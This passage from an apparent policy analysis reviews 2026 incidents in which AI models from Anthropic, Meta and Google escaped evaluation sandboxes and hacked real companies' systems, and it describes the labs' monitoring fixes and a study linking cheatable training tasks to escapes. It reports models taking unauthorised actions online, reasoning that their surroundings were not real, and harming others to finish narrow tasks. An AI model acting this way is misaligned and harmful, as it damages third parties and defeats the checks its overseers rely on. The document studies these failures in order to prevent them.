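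In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By the end of August it attributed them to both, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It cited the models' motivated reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests.

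That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month so that staff could repair them, and staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. But "what this work missed was evaluations", it wrote, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some risky tests live, but had mostly just run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

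Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. OpenAI's responders now face the same danger. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is closed, check that tasks can be solved and monitor the model throughout.

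This response included new research in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model without that training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment strengthens the case that flawed training tasks contribute to such incidents and gives enforcement staff a better reason to remove those tasks.

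Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* quoted Irregular as saying this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. That decision would be a natural point for a launch gate on internal work.

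OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta organise safety very differently, yet all three had models break into real systems during tests, so it is unlikely that any one reporting line caused the problem. The comparison is weaker because Anthropic and Meta used the same contractor. Their incidents, and Google's, partly reflect a single mistake in that contractor's test environment, which shows that a shared contractor can defeat several companies' precautions at once.

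Google's incidents happened in May. The company confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them in September (Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). By then it was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The blogger Willison (2026) noted that Google had known about the incidents since July. Google said they did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems. But a harmless break-in can reveal the same fault in a test environment as a damaging one, and Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because OpenAI had published details of a failure.
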